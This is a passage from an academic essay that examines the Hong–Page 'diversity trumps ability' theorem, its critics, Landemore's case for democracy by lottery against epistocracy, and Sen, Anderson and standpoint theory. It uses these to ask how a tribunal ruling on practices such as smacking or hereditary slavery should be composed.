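Hong and Page presented the theorem as the logic behind their simulation. Thompson replied that the simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and she is clearly right. The theorem assumes that for every point below the highest, at least one agent can move from it to a higher one. On a circle of 2,000 points, if the longest step is 20, an agent can leave the second-highest point only if the highest is among the next twenty, which happens on about one circle in a hundred. On the others, all 6,840 agents are stuck there. Lower points also trap every agent when none of the next twenty points is higher, which is true of about one point in 21, or roughly 95 on each circle. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend the simulation but accept that it does not meet this condition.

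The simulation therefore has to be judged without the theorem's support, but its results are unaffected. They may be more useful for tribunals than the theorem, which does not apply if every available judge shares a blind spot. The agents in the simulation shared dozens of blind spots, and random groups still did better than groups of the best agents. The shared blind spots ruled out a perfect score, but the random groups still benefited from having different steps to try.

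Real problems may have far more than 2,000 possible solutions. Marco LiCalzi and Oktay Surucu studied such problems in *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* (2012), and found conditions under which a team needs to grow only slightly as the problem becomes more complex. The bound in Hong and Page's proof gives a similar result. If the least likely agent comes up one time in ten, 116 draws are enough to bring the chance of a shared sticking point below 1% with 2,000 solutions, and 182 are enough with two million. This holds only if the pool always contains an agent who can move on from a sticking point, however large the problem. LiCalzi and Surucu also found that a team of any size may fail if its members are not creative enough, and that it has to be larger if their abilities are positively correlated.

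### Randomness or diversity?

Thompson attributed the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have known for decades that randomness can make algorithms more efficient. To test her explanation, she built groups of ten agents with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. If diversity were the cause, these groups should have done better than random ones, but all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

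The test is limited by its measure of diversity, which compares agents position by position and so counts even (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different. A group can therefore get a perfect score without having many different step sizes. For example, the ten agents (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) and so on, round to (10, 1, 2), all differ from one another in all three positions, but together they have only ten of the twenty possible step sizes. Ten random agents have about sixteen on average.

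Thompson's own figures show that the measure captures little of the difference between groups. Her sample random group had almost twice as many step sizes as her ten best agents, but it scored only 131 to their 120, out of a possible 135.

In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) defended the original explanation and argued that the failure of Thompson's test shows the need to be clearer about what functional diversity is and how to measure it. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, measured it by coverage, the number of available step sizes that a group's members have between them. Groups they built to have as much coverage as possible did significantly better than random ones. Random selection, then, is just a fairly good way of getting coverage, and would be most useful to someone who could not tell which agents had which steps. Even Kuehn thought the discussion of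 randomisation was valuable for people who use the result to defend democracy.

Thompson also objected to calling the measure "diversity." It records how much two lists disagree, so Hong and Page could just as well have called it "hostility" and concluded that hostility trumps ability. Coverage partly meets this objection, because extra steps get a group unstuck whatever the measure is called. But this explanation is about lists of numbers and doesn't identify which differences between people, if any, work like extra steps.

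Kuehn thought that people who raise objections of this kind don't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, and Grim and colleagues noted that almost any computer model of social life is artificial. These defences work if the model is meant to show that something is possible. But Page used the model to advise employers on hiring two hundred people, so he needed evidence that the employers' problem resembled it.

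### When expertise wins

The "best" agents may also be a poor model of able people. On Hong and Page's circle, the value of each point is independent of its neighbours' values, so steps that work well on one circle are no more likely than any others to work well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the top agents are better described as the luckiest. Somebody who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars ought to be good at judging next year's too, but the original simulation doesn't include ability that carries over in this way.

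They therefore gave the circle some structure by setting random heights only at scattered points and drawing straight lines between them, so that neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the scattered points. When it is zero, the circle is fully random, as in the original model, and higher factors give longer slopes.

On these smoother circles, success on one circle began to carry over to others. On random circles, each step size belonged to between 20% and 30% of the nine best agents. At a smoothing factor of 1, almost all of the best agents had a step of one. At a factor of 4, 96% of them had a step of twelve as well. An agent can climb any slope with a step of one, and a step of twelve gives it the best chance of crossing a valley to another slope. An agent with both will do well on most circles of this kind, which is much closer to what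 people mean by expertise.

The random groups lost their lead at about the same point. With nine agents and steps of up to twelve, they did better on average when the smoothing factor was below 4, and the best groups did better when it was above 4. But the best groups' lead was very small. At a factor of 6 they averaged 0.760, against 0.756 for the random groups.

Random groups sometimes beat groups of experts even on smooth circles. At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups did better again when the longest possible step rose to 24. Grim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, random groups win if the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. Random selection also did better with larger groups.

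Changing how the group worked also removed much of the experts' advantage on smoother circles. Instead of taking turns, the agents in a "tournament" all search from the same point, and the group adopts the best result before trying again. Hong and Page had seen no apparent difference between the two methods on random circles. In many of the settings, groups that mixed top performers with random agents did better than groups of either kind alone.

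If moral cases are like points on a smooth circle, so that similar cases have similar answers, a judge who has ruled well on birching should have an advantage in ruling on caning. If they are more like points on the original circle, experience with one case would not help with the next, and there would be little reason to look for experts. Nobody has measured which comparison is more accurate. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise the use of the result in debates about whether democracies make better decisions than experts.

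In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) doubt that the original simulation compares diversity with ability. In nearly half of their runs with ten agents and steps of up to twelve, the random group had every possible step size. (They report that it lacked more than two step sizes in 13% of cases, but by direct calculation 13% is the chance of lacking two or more.) A group with every step size searches everything within reach, so it would win however well the best agents' steps suited the problem.

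In work published in 2021, Reijula and Kuorikoski made ability matter more by adding a "stairway" to the random circle. This is a sequence of rising values that an agent can climb only with the right steps, such as five and twelve. The number of different steps needed measures the problem's complexity. When three were needed, small groups of the best agents generally did better than small random groups, but this lead disappeared once groups had more than ten members. Over a range of settings, the best agents did clearly better when the group was small and the problem simple, and random groups did slightly better when the group was large and the problem complex. This pattern is more plausible than a general advantage for either kind of group, because a small team cannot contain every skill, so it matters more that the few it has are the right ones.

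Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested a model that Hong and Page had published in 2001. A solution in this model is a string of yes-or-no decisions, written as ones and zeros, and a heuristic reverses some of them. For example, a heuristic that reverses the last digit turns 101 into 100. This seems closer to a real problem with many parts than a walk round a circle does. They found no systematic difference between random and best groups when the starting points and the order of the heuristics varied, but the best groups did better when both were fixed.

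They blame the model for this. The values are again random, so they have no pattern that an expert could use. The heuristics are also weak, because using one twice cancels its effect, whereas repeating a step on the circle leads to a new point. An agent with four heuristics can therefore reach at most 16 of the 4,096 solutions to a problem with twelve decisions.

The same model offers some evidence about adding people to a team. Hong and Page had proved that an extra problem solver can contribute more than the one before. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that this happened 23% of the time in groups of three, but only 12% in groups of eight. On average, each new member contributed less than the last.

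### What survives

Hong and Page's result does refute one natural rule for choosing a team, that of ranking the candidates and taking those at the top. Conor Mayo-Wilson, commenting on the work by Grim and colleagues, gives the example of a relay coach, who should obviously pick the fastest runners. The rule works there because a fast runner saves about as much time in one team as in another. Hong and Page showed that the rule is not a conceptual truth, because in some kinds of problem solving, what a member adds depends on what the others can already do.

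This leaves a conditional claim about complementary skills. A varied team can beat a team of top scorers if the top scorers get stuck in the same places and the others can get past them. The others must also not be much worse overall, and the team has to recognise an improvement when someone finds one. The models can't show how often real teams meet these conditions. The last condition has recently come into question even for science. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) starts from the observation that scientists may disagree about how good an approach is even when they have all engaged with it.

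The claim also gives little support to choosing people at random or simply because they differ. Groups built for coverage did better than random ones, and Reijula and Kuorikoski note that a manager who already knew which skills would help should recruit for those. Romaniega goes further and says that the theorem doesn't require diversity at all, only someone more able at the points where the others fail. This is partly a difference in wording, but the correction is useful because a test of average performance can miss this kind of ability. In the four-solution example, agent 2 scores lower than agent 1 but is the only agent that can get from C to D.

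Suppose the nine best-qualified candidates for a panel on corporal punishment are all lawyers, and none of them can tell whether smacking causes depression or merely tends to occur in the same families. The panel may then gain more from a statistician with a lower overall score than from the ninth lawyer, but it would not gain more from a tenth lawyer who comes from another country and reads the studies as the other nine do.

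## Landemore's extension to political judgement and the case for choosing by competence

Hong and Page compared teams drawn from a pool of capable problem solvers. Landemore (2012) extended their result to whole political systems in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. She argued that democracy is likely to make better decisions than rule by any smaller group, because more people bring more ways of thinking. If she is right, a tribunal of ordinary people might judge values better than one of eminent lawyers or philosophers.

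### The argument in steps

Landemore divides a democratic decision into two stages. People first deliberate, identifying a problem and proposing solutions, and then choose one of the proposals by majority vote. She treats deliberation as the kind of problem solving that Hong and Page modelled, and voting as prediction, because each voter is in effect forecasting which option will turn out best.

For deliberation, Landemore relies on the theorem and concludes that how differently members think matters more than how able they are. For voting, she relies on another of Page's results, about averaging predictions, and concludes that diversity matters as much as ability. Her example is a presidential election in which some voters look at the candidates' competence on social issues and others at their competence on fiscal issues. These voters tend to be wrong about different candidates, so the majority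 can be right even when many individuals are wrong. Romaniega disputes her reading of the mathematics here as well.

In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2012) adds her own step to the argument, which is that the easiest way to make a group more cognitively diverse is to add people. She reasons that if twelve people are more diverse than one, then 43 are more diverse, and therefore smarter, than twelve. She calls this the "Numbers Trump Ability Theorem", although it is a hypothesis about people and she offers no proof. She argues that people are born with different mental abilities and go on to have different experiences, whereas selecting the best tends to produce a group with the same training. She therefore thinks it is worth adding people, at least up to a point, even if they lower the average ability.

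Millions of people cannot hold a discussion together, so the final step in Landemore's argument is how to choose a smaller body. She argues that elections favour the rich, the educated and people with certain personalities. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and a large random sample will contain roughly the same mix of ways of thinking as the population. She argues that this diversity more than makes up for the members having only average ability.

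Landemore still holds this view. Her latest book, *Politics Without Politicians*, again draws on Page's work and proposes replacing elected politicians with a large assembly chosen by lot (reviewed in Nwanevu 2026, *Can We Save Democracy?*).

Landemore's best real example comes from New Haven, Connecticut, where residents of the Wooster Square neighbourhood met to discuss muggings on a bridge. The police had posted a car nearby, but the muggings continued whenever it was away. Somebody suggested lighting the bridge. A city technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights difficult, and somebody else asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said that these cost at least $5,000 each, which the city could not afford. Another participant then suggested using federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps, and as of November 2010 Landemore knew of no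 muggings there since the party held to celebrate the lamps.

This example illustrates well how one person can take over where another gets stuck, but it is weaker evidence that numbers trump ability. The technician and the accountant contributed because they had expert knowledge, and nobody knows what a small team of engineers and crime specialists would have proposed. Everyone at the meetings also shared the goal of reducing muggings, and Landemore herself says that different goals would have made the problem harder to solve.

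### What *Twelve Angry Men* relies on

Landemore's favourite illustration is the 1957 film *Twelve Angry Men*, about a jury in a murder trial. Eleven of the twelve jurors first vote guilty. Juror 8 has doubts but cannot say exactly what is wrong with the case. As the jurors talk, others identify specific problems. One grew up in a slum and knows how people hold a switchblade, which doesn't fit the angle of the wound. The oldest remembers marks on a witness's nose, which suggest that she wears glasses and may not have had them on at the time of the killing. All twelve eventually vote to acquit. Landemore concludes that a little cognitive diversity can make up for a lot of individual incompetence.

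Several features of a criminal trial make this possible. Either the defendant killed his father or he didn't, whatever the jury decides. (The film never reveals which, so the "right answer" is only that the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt.) The law has already settled that murder is a crime and how strong the proof must be. The jurors can also test much of the evidence in the jury room, for example by re-enacting and timing a witness's walk to his front door.

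The story also depends on the jury having to be unanimous. Landemore's model ends with a majority vote, and under majority rule this jury would have convicted by eleven to one on the first ballot. A lone dissenter can change a ruling only if the others have a reason to keep listening, which the unanimity rule gave these jurors.

The film doesn't compare the jurors with experts either. Twelve forensic pathologists might have noticed the angle of the wound immediately. The jurors are all white men, so the film is no argument for diversity of sex or race, although differences of age and class matter to the plot.

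Nwanevu objects that deciding whether somebody committed murder is fundamentally different from deciding whether a country should have a death penalty. This is largely right, but some of a value tribunal's work does resemble the jury's work in the film. The court in Hadijatou Mani's case, for example, had to decide whether she had been a wife or a slave. A judge who knew how such households work might have noticed something in the testimony that the others missed. A panel on smacking could use the same kind of help with the evidence of harm, but it would still have to decide how much harm is too much, which evidence alone cannot settle.

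### What Landemore says about ethnicity and gender

Landemore is much more cautious about identity diversity than her conclusions might suggest. She thinks cognitive diversity is "likely correlated" with differences of gender, ethnicity and culture, but warns against confusing it with them. She writes that what matters is how people see and interpret the world, rather than their social backgrounds or values. Her strongest statement on this in her essay on why the many are smarter is in a footnote, where she says that positive discrimination has epistemic benefits, as well as being fair, if, and to the extent that, cognitive diversity is correlated with gender or ethnic diversity. She doesn't try to show that this correlation exists.

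She also doubts that quotas are a good way to get cognitive diversity, though they might be better than nothing when a purely random draw is impossible. She calls it "silly at best, essentializing at worst" to predict whether a black single mother or a white farmer will improve discussion of topics that nobody has chosen yet. On some questions, the useful division might be between animal lovers and librarians.

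In her more recent proposals, Landemore pays closer attention to demographic categories. According to Nwanevu, she now argues that careful statistical work could make each assembly match the population's demographics as closely as possible. He replies that two people with the same demographic profile may hold different views, respond differently to arguments and have different experiences. Landemore had herself pointed out that people who share an identity may not think alike.

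Landemore's objection to quotas depends on not knowing what an assembly will discuss. When the subject is known, she accepts that it would generally be better to overrepresent unusual perspectives. She mentions a 2001 public consultation in Australia about the situation of Aboriginal people, who were less than 3% of the population. The organisers deliberately recruited more of them than a random draw would have produced. She treats this as an exception, because both the subject and the relevant minority were clear in advance.

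A tribunal set up to rule on a single practice would be in the same position. On Landemore's reasoning, a tribunal on hereditary slavery in Mali should deliberately include people of slave descent, because they are likely to know things about the practice that others do not. This supports choosing particular members for a particular question, but gives no reason to prefer a tribunal that is mixed by ethnicity or religion in general. Her argument for a lottery fits a permanent court better, because nobody can know in advance which cases it will hear.

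### Lotteries and small tribunals

A lottery reproduces the diversity of a population only if it picks enough people. If a fraction *f* of the population has some relevant kind of knowledge, the chance that *n* random members all lack it is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Temedt estimates that about 4.4% of Malians are of slave descent. A tribunal of nine drawn by lot would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of them, and an assembly of a hundred would have about a 1% chance.

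The same difficulty affects Landemore's answer to people who fear that a lottery could hand power to extremists. Her answer works for parliaments but not for a body the size of a court. She imagines a country in which a quarter of the people are white supremacists and a lottery picks fifty representatives every four years. The chance that any one draw gives the white supremacists a majority is 0.0038%, and it would take 72,924 years for the chance of this ever happening to reach 50%. With nine members instead of fifty, the chance at each draw is about 4.9%, and the chance of it ever happening would reach 50% in only about 55 years.

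Landemore acknowledges that majority rule amplifies mistakes that most voters share, such as racist prejudice. She thinks this is unlikely to be a serious problem if voters are minimally sophisticated and society encourages dissent. But on the Isle of Man, more than two-thirds of the electorate had signed a petition in favour of birching, so nine islanders chosen by lot would have had about an 89% chance of including a majority who had signed. Discussion might have changed their minds, but they would have started much further from the European court's ruling than the court's own judges did.

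Kelly (2014), in *Democracy as the rule of a small many*, makes a related objection to the numbers claim. Suppose a country contains every possible way of thinking, but 99.99% of the people share one of them. A lottery there would produce an assembly whose members nearly all think alike. Kelly argues that large countries drift this way because parties and mass media spread a few ways of presenting each issue. He infers this from how politics works and has no measurements of how people think, so the extent of the drift is uncertain. But he is right that a bigger population does not necessarily supply a more varied group of judges.

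### The case for choosing by competence

The obvious alternative is to choose people who judge well. Epistocracy, or rule by those judged more knowledgeable or competent, can include most voters. A country that excluded only the least informed 5% of its voters would be an epistocracy, but it would still have millions of voters and almost every way of thinking. Landemore's comparison between the many and the few hardly applies to such a system.

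In 2014 Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, argued that Landemore needed to show that democracy does better than even mild epistocracy, and that nobody could settle the matter a priori. He wrote that there is ample evidence that citizens make systematic errors, so her argument may apply only to idealised situations. He also suggested that Page's work might better support using many diverse experts than many diverse amateurs.

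Landemore replied the same year that she was building a model in which only the number of decision makers varies. She claimed that under plausible conditions the model democracy would do better than the model oligarchy. This is a reasonable defence of using models, but it concedes a good deal to Brennan. Landemore had already called her argument "purely a priori" and said that applying it to real democracies would require further argument about whether its assumptions hold.

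Landemore asked in her 2021 book with Brennan what excluding anyone would achieve. Romaniega quotes her answer that one more uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome", because deliberation filters out bad reasoning. But the uninformed also vote, and if the discussion fails to persuade them, their mistaken votes count as much as anyone else's. On a panel of nine, five mistaken members decide the case.

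Her other reply to Brennan is better. She argued that sooner or later an epistocracy will face a problem on which it needs the people it left out. In Mali, hereditary slavery keeps some of its victims out of school, so a tribunal judging slavery that chose its members by a test of general knowledge would tend to exclude the people who know the practice best.

Paul Quirk, a political scientist, criticised the evidence behind Landemore's argument. He thought Hong and Page's computer experiments were strongly biased towards their result and essentially uninformative about real political decisions. Landemore answered that Hong and Page were themselves interested in applying their results to the real world. So she had not misread their aims, but their interest isn't evidence that the experiments resemble politics.

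Quirk also complained that Landemore ignored how well different institutions gather information from outside. This matters a great deal for a tribunal, because nine lawyers can learn much of what a statistician, a social worker and a former slave know by hearing them as witnesses, without giving any of them a seat. But a panel of ordinary people can call witnesses too. In Deliberative Polls, random samples of citizens receive briefing material and question experts as they discuss an issue. The fair comparison is therefore between two panels that hear the same evidence.

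Some evidence suggests that ordinary people cope well in such conditions. Landemore counts more than 700 citizens' panels in over 50 countries by 2023, and she argues that they do as well as professional politicians or better. But Nwanevu points out that she describes the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate only as comparable to what a parliament could have produced. This evidence counts against dismissing ordinary people as incompetent, but it doesn't show that they outperform people chosen for their competence.

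Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, uses Hong and Page's results against Landemore, arguing that they suggest at least some non-democratic bodies would make better decisions than a democracy. This is plausible because Hong and Page's ideal was a group both able and diverse, and someone who could select for both qualities would have no reason to include everybody.

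Against epistocracy, Landemore argues that on most political questions the whole group knows better than any part of it that we could identify in advance. She cites the ancient Athenians, who listened only to engineers about how to build a warship but let any citizen speak about the public good. Her argument is strongest when the questions are varied and unpredictable. It is weaker for a tribunal on smacking, because we would know in advance that it needed somebody who understood statistics.

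Romaniega goes further and argues that Landemore's numbers theorem, properly applied, supports a version of epistocracy. The Hong–Page theorem assumes that no member ever makes a solution worse. Landemore restates this as the much weaker requirement that people be relatively smart, or at least not too dumb. If some people do make solutions worse, adding everyone can do harm. Romaniega therefore rewrites her claim as a case for including everybody above some threshold of ability. He also draws the opposite conclusion from her point about unpredictable problems. If nobody knows what problems are coming, it seems prudent to choose people who are competent to handle them. He doesn't endorse the rewritten theorem, since he thinks little can be learned from the original. He tentatively proposes giving everyone at least one vote and better-informed people more.

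He also accuses Landemore of contradicting herself. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always ends up agreeing on the right answer, yet in her 2014 reply to Quirk, Landemore wrote that she did not need to assume away disagreement. If she answered that the theorem is an idealisation that real groups only approximate, she would need to show that an imperfect random group still beats the best agent. In the theorem, the random group wins because it is perfect and the best agent isn't.

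The critics have the stronger argument about the mathematics. Nothing in Hong and Page's work supports including everyone rather than a large and varied group of able people. But the critics' case for an alternative requires a way to tell who is able.

### Who is good at judging values?

Ability is easy to measure in Hong and Page's model because the value function scores every solution, but nobody has such scores for rulings on smacking.

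Competence in judging values would presumably include knowing the relevant facts, applying a principle consistently and understanding the lives of the people affected. It should also include not being swayed by things that don't matter, such as the order in which cases come up. Tests could measure some of these qualities. But people can have most of them and still reach abhorrent conclusions, as a well-informed and consistent defender of slavery does.

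Moral philosophers are natural candidates for the role of expert, and some already sit on ethics committees. David Archard (2011), in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts*, rejects several familiar reasons for doubting their expertise, including their disagreements with one another and the lack of a clear way to identify moral experts. His own reason for doubt is that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. He allows that philosophers may be better at working out a full set of judgments from it, but he thinks autonomy and democracy give others reason not to simply defer to them.

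On this view, a philosopher might help a tribunal find a criterion, as the judges did for "degrading" punishment in Tyrer's case, but would have no special authority over the verdict. The view's weakness is that common sense can be mistaken. For much of history, many ordinary people thought slavery acceptable, and somebody had to recognise that they were wrong.

Even if some people have better moral judgment than others, it may be impossible to tell who they are. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath emphasises that we have no independent check on moral judgment. We can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see if it rains, but we could test someone's judgment about corporal punishment only if we already knew the right answers about it.

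The political philosopher Daniel Viehoff made a similar point in *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (Knight, Landemore and colleagues, 2016). Someone who is bad at judging what is right, he said, is often bad at judging who is good at it. He meant this as a problem for democrats too, because citizens usually cannot tell how reliable their fellow voters are. The public might therefore have no good reason to trust either the lottery or the expert panel on grounds of accuracy, so his point doesn't favour the lottery.

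In the same discussion, Landemore admitted that moral questions are harder than factual ones, since we can't just say that abolishing slavery "works better". She tentatively suggested testing whether a decision agrees with norms that are spreading among nations, such as human rights and the abolition of torture. This would at least be measurable. But a norm can spread because powerful countries promote it, and acceptance of slavery was once widespread too. A tribunal that scored well on this test might only be good at predicting what people will come to believe.

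Resistance to irrelevant influences is easier to measure, and philosophers have not done well at it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested it in experiments published in 2012 and 2015. One scenario was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. In one version the bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in another the bystander can stop it only by pushing somebody in front of it. People who consider the pushing case first are more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order shouldn't matter, but it affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people. In the earlier study it also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

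The later study also used a version of a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and one programme will save 200 of them for certain. People like this programme better when they read that 200 will be saved than when they read that 400 will die, though the outcome is the same. Philosophers were again as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to stop and consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they were experts on the issues.

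These results count against choosing judges just because they have a philosophy degree. They don't show that philosophers judge values worse than other people, since the effects were about the same size in both groups. The participants also answered short hypothetical questions by themselves, whereas a court has months to consider a case, and one judge can point out that another has been misled by the wording.

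### What a tribunal chosen for competence would need to show

Supporters of a tribunal chosen for competence would first have to say what they were selecting for and show that it predicts good rulings. Easy cases such as hereditary slavery would be a poor test. Candidates could instead estimate facts that researchers will be able to check later, such as how many parents would end up in court under a smacking ban. They could also judge the same cases in different orders and under different descriptions, to show whose answers change. Someone who did well would have shown good factual judgment and some consistency, both useful to a tribunal.

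These tests would leave out the weighing of false exclusions against false tolerations. A candidate who is excellent at reading evidence may estimate harm better than others, but it doesn't follow that she is better at deciding how many parents it is worth prosecuting to protect one child. Two candidates with perfect scores on the factual questions could disagree completely about this.

The selectors would also have to assess the members as a group, because the nine highest scorers might all miss the same things. And since any tribunal can take expert advice, a panel of high scorers would have to do better than a random panel that heard the same experts to justify choosing by competence. Researchers could give both kinds of panel the same case files and compare their factual estimates and their consistency. They could also record where the panels' verdicts differed, but they would have no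 agreed way to judge which verdicts were right.

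## Arguments for diverse bodies that do not depend on the theorem

People who disagree about smacking can still ask whether a tribunal was in a position to notice its own mistakes. Some philosophers think a tribunal whose members live similar lives is not, and their arguments don't depend on Hong and Page's theorem. They differ on what to add, proposing outsiders, people who live under the practice, or a whole system of institutions that can challenge one another.

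### Open and closed impartiality

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) distinguishes closed impartiality, in which only the members of a society judge its arrangements, from open impartiality, in which they also consider the judgments of disinterested people from elsewhere.

Amartya Sen's main example of closed impartiality comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles the citizens of a society would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows his or her own interests. A man who doesn't know whether he is rich cannot tilt the rules in his own favour. But the veil hides only what distinguishes citizens from one another, so any prejudice they all share remains. Sen calls this problem procedural parochialism. He grants that much of Rawls's other work is open to outside arguments, and Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, contends that Rawls's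 theory of justice has room for them too. A tribunal can have the problem Sen describes even if Rawls's theory does not.

Sen takes the open version from Adam Smith, who advised people to examine their conduct as an "impartial spectator" would. Smith's example was the killing of newborn babies, which almost all the ancient Greek states allowed. In Sen's view, the Athenians thought the practice necessary because they were unfamiliar with societies that managed well without it. Choosing abler Athenians would hardly have helped, since Plato and Aristotle, who were about as able as anyone in Athens, both supported the practice.

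Sen explains how position can mislead people with an example from astronomy. Seen from the earth, the sun and the moon look about the same size, and anyone else on earth can confirm this. A thousand more observers on earth would say the same, so their agreement tells us nothing about how big the sun really is. A tenth judge from the same society may add just as little to the first nine. (The comparison isn't perfect, because astronomers can calculate the true sizes and moral philosophers have no equivalent method.)

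An outsider can raise a question that the locals have not thought to ask, often with evidence that people live perfectly well without the practice. Sen does not claim that outsiders are usually right. He allows that the locals may listen to a foreign argument and reject it, and that they may sometimes reject all such arguments.

A judge working alone can imagine how a stranger would see the case, but her upbringing also shapes the strangers she imagines, so they may only repeat her own opinions. Smith wrote that the ideal spectator often needs to be woken by a real one.

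The relevant diversity here is experience of living under different customs, and nationality is only a rough guide to it. An Athenian panel on infanticide could have added judges from several other Greek cities without adding anyone who had lived in a society without the practice. But a judge from a country that bans all smacking could tell a panel on smacking how many parents the authorities had prosecuted and whether family life had suffered.

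If Sen is right, outsiders will help most with old local customs whose defenders say society could not do without them, and much less with errors that nearly all societies share. For most of history, slavery was probably one of these shared errors. The historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery anywhere before the British one of the 1700s. A visitor from another country would therefore have been unlikely to object, though slaves themselves periodically attacked the institution.

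Sen also doesn't expect impartial people to agree about everything. A person can be sure that slavery is unjust without knowing whether a top tax rate of 40% is more just than one of 39%. Judges with different principles may likewise agree that one practice is worse than all the acceptable alternatives but disagree about how to rank those alternatives. Such partial agreement suits a value tribunal, which only has to decide what is intolerable. But competing arguments about smacking might all survive scrutiny, and Sen's approach would then leave the tribunal without an answer.

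### Learning from the people who live under a practice

In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared the Hong–Page theorem, as a defence of democracy, with a theorem about majority voting and with John Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment. She preferred Dewey's account because it makes sense of the different knowledge that citizens bring, the way discussion interacts with voting, and the feedback that governments get from elections and protests.

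Dewey's account differs most clearly from Hong and Page's in how people get feedback. Hong and Page's agents know the value of a solution as soon as they reach it. Dewey's citizens often find out whether a policy is any good by living with it, and those who suffer from it are likely to find out first.

Anderson applied the same approach to the abolition of slavery. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013), she observes that a right against enslavement won nearly worldwide acceptance during the 19th century, and that most people now regard this as moral learning. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023), she argues that we can check this judgment without assuming that our present beliefs are right, by looking at how the change came about. If people changed their minds because they corrected a bias, or because they tried a new way of living and learned from it, we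 have some reason to think that the new belief is better.

We can assess a tribunal this way even when nobody agrees about the correct verdict. The test isn't neutral, because people can disagree about what counts as a bias. A slaveholder, for example, might have said that pity biased the abolitionists. The test works best where we can recognise the bias without first settling the moral question, as when a judge profits from the practice being judged or makes claims about other people's lives that those people deny.

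Anderson (2015) concluded from the history of American abolitionism that argument alone, including appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule, had largely failed to correct the biases that supported slavery. This could happen because a slaveholder who applies the Golden Rule has to imagine being treated as he treats his slaves. If he believes that slaves are content and need a master, he can imagine their lives wrongly and keep a clear conscience. Somebody who has been a slave can tell him what he has got wrong.

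Abolition also left open what freedom would mean in practice. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments. The people running an experiment have to choose how to judge whether it has worked, and their interests can affect that choice. A planter might judge the new system a failure by its sugar exports, while a family that had left his plantation to farm its own land would judge it a success. Anderson argues that the freed people's disputes over the terms of their work were critical in shaping ideas of freedom. She thinks societies are more likely to correct a moral bias when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

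Her evidence concerns whole societies over many decades, in which protest and political conflict mattered as well as discussion. It is a good reason for the people affected to take part somewhere in the process. But the history of abolition does not show how one former slave would fare on a tribunal with eight lawyers.

### Standpoint theory

Feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie, have developed a more general account, standpoint theory, which holds that people's position in society affects what they are likely to notice and understand. It also holds that people at the bottom of a hierarchy can come to understand some things about it better than people at the top. A slave has to learn her master's moods and habits to keep out of trouble, but he can get by knowing very little about her life. She also has less to gain than he does from believing that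 the arrangement is fair.

This advantage covers only some subjects. Knowing how a master controls his household does not make someone an expert on how to draft a law against slavery. The advantage is also not automatic. A woman whose family taught her from childhood that God made her a slave may well believe it. Standpoint theorists say that people have to achieve a standpoint, usually by comparing experiences with others in the same position and working out what causes them. They do not claim that every slave understands slavery better than every observer.

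Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice's dissent in Tyrer's case shows why this qualification matters. He admitted that his own education, in which beating was a normal punishment for schoolboys, might colour his view. He could not remember any boy feeling degraded by a beating. He had seen the practice much more closely than many judges would have, and he used that experience to defend it. Many adults who were smacked as children reason similarly.

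The argument is harder to apply to smacking. In a country where most parents smack, almost any panel will include people who, like Fitzmaurice, have experienced it. The people now subject to it are children, who cannot sit as judges, so a tribunal would have to learn from them in other ways, such as interviews.

On this argument, the relevant difference between members is their relation to the practice. A tribunal without anyone who has been subjected to the practice should tend to underestimate its harm, and so commit more false tolerations. But people are also subjected to bans. Parents who have faced prosecution under a smacking ban know things about it that its campaigners may miss, and a tribunal without such parents might commit more false exclusions.

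### Institutions that can correct themselves

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who writes on human rights, starts from a complaint opposite to Sen's. Many people suspect that international human rights are themselves parochial and merely express the values of the societies that promoted them. *The Challenge of Ethical-Cultural Pluralism to the Universality of Human Rights* (2019) warns that people often confuse different forms of this complaint. A relativist form would undermine any value tribunal, because it leaves no common standard for a ruling to meet. But someone who rejects relativism can still worry that the people who wrote the list of rights mistook their own habits for universal requirements.

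Buchanan argued in 2008 that institutions could help to answer this worry. On this account, philosophers begin with a provisional idea of what human rights are, and courts and treaty bodies use it to decide cases. The cases make the idea more definite and reveal problems that lead people to revise it. How far we should trust the result therefore depends on how well the institutions let people challenge and change it. In *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse* (2018), Buchanan also treats law as organised moral reasoning that closes some basic questions to debate, but only provisionally.

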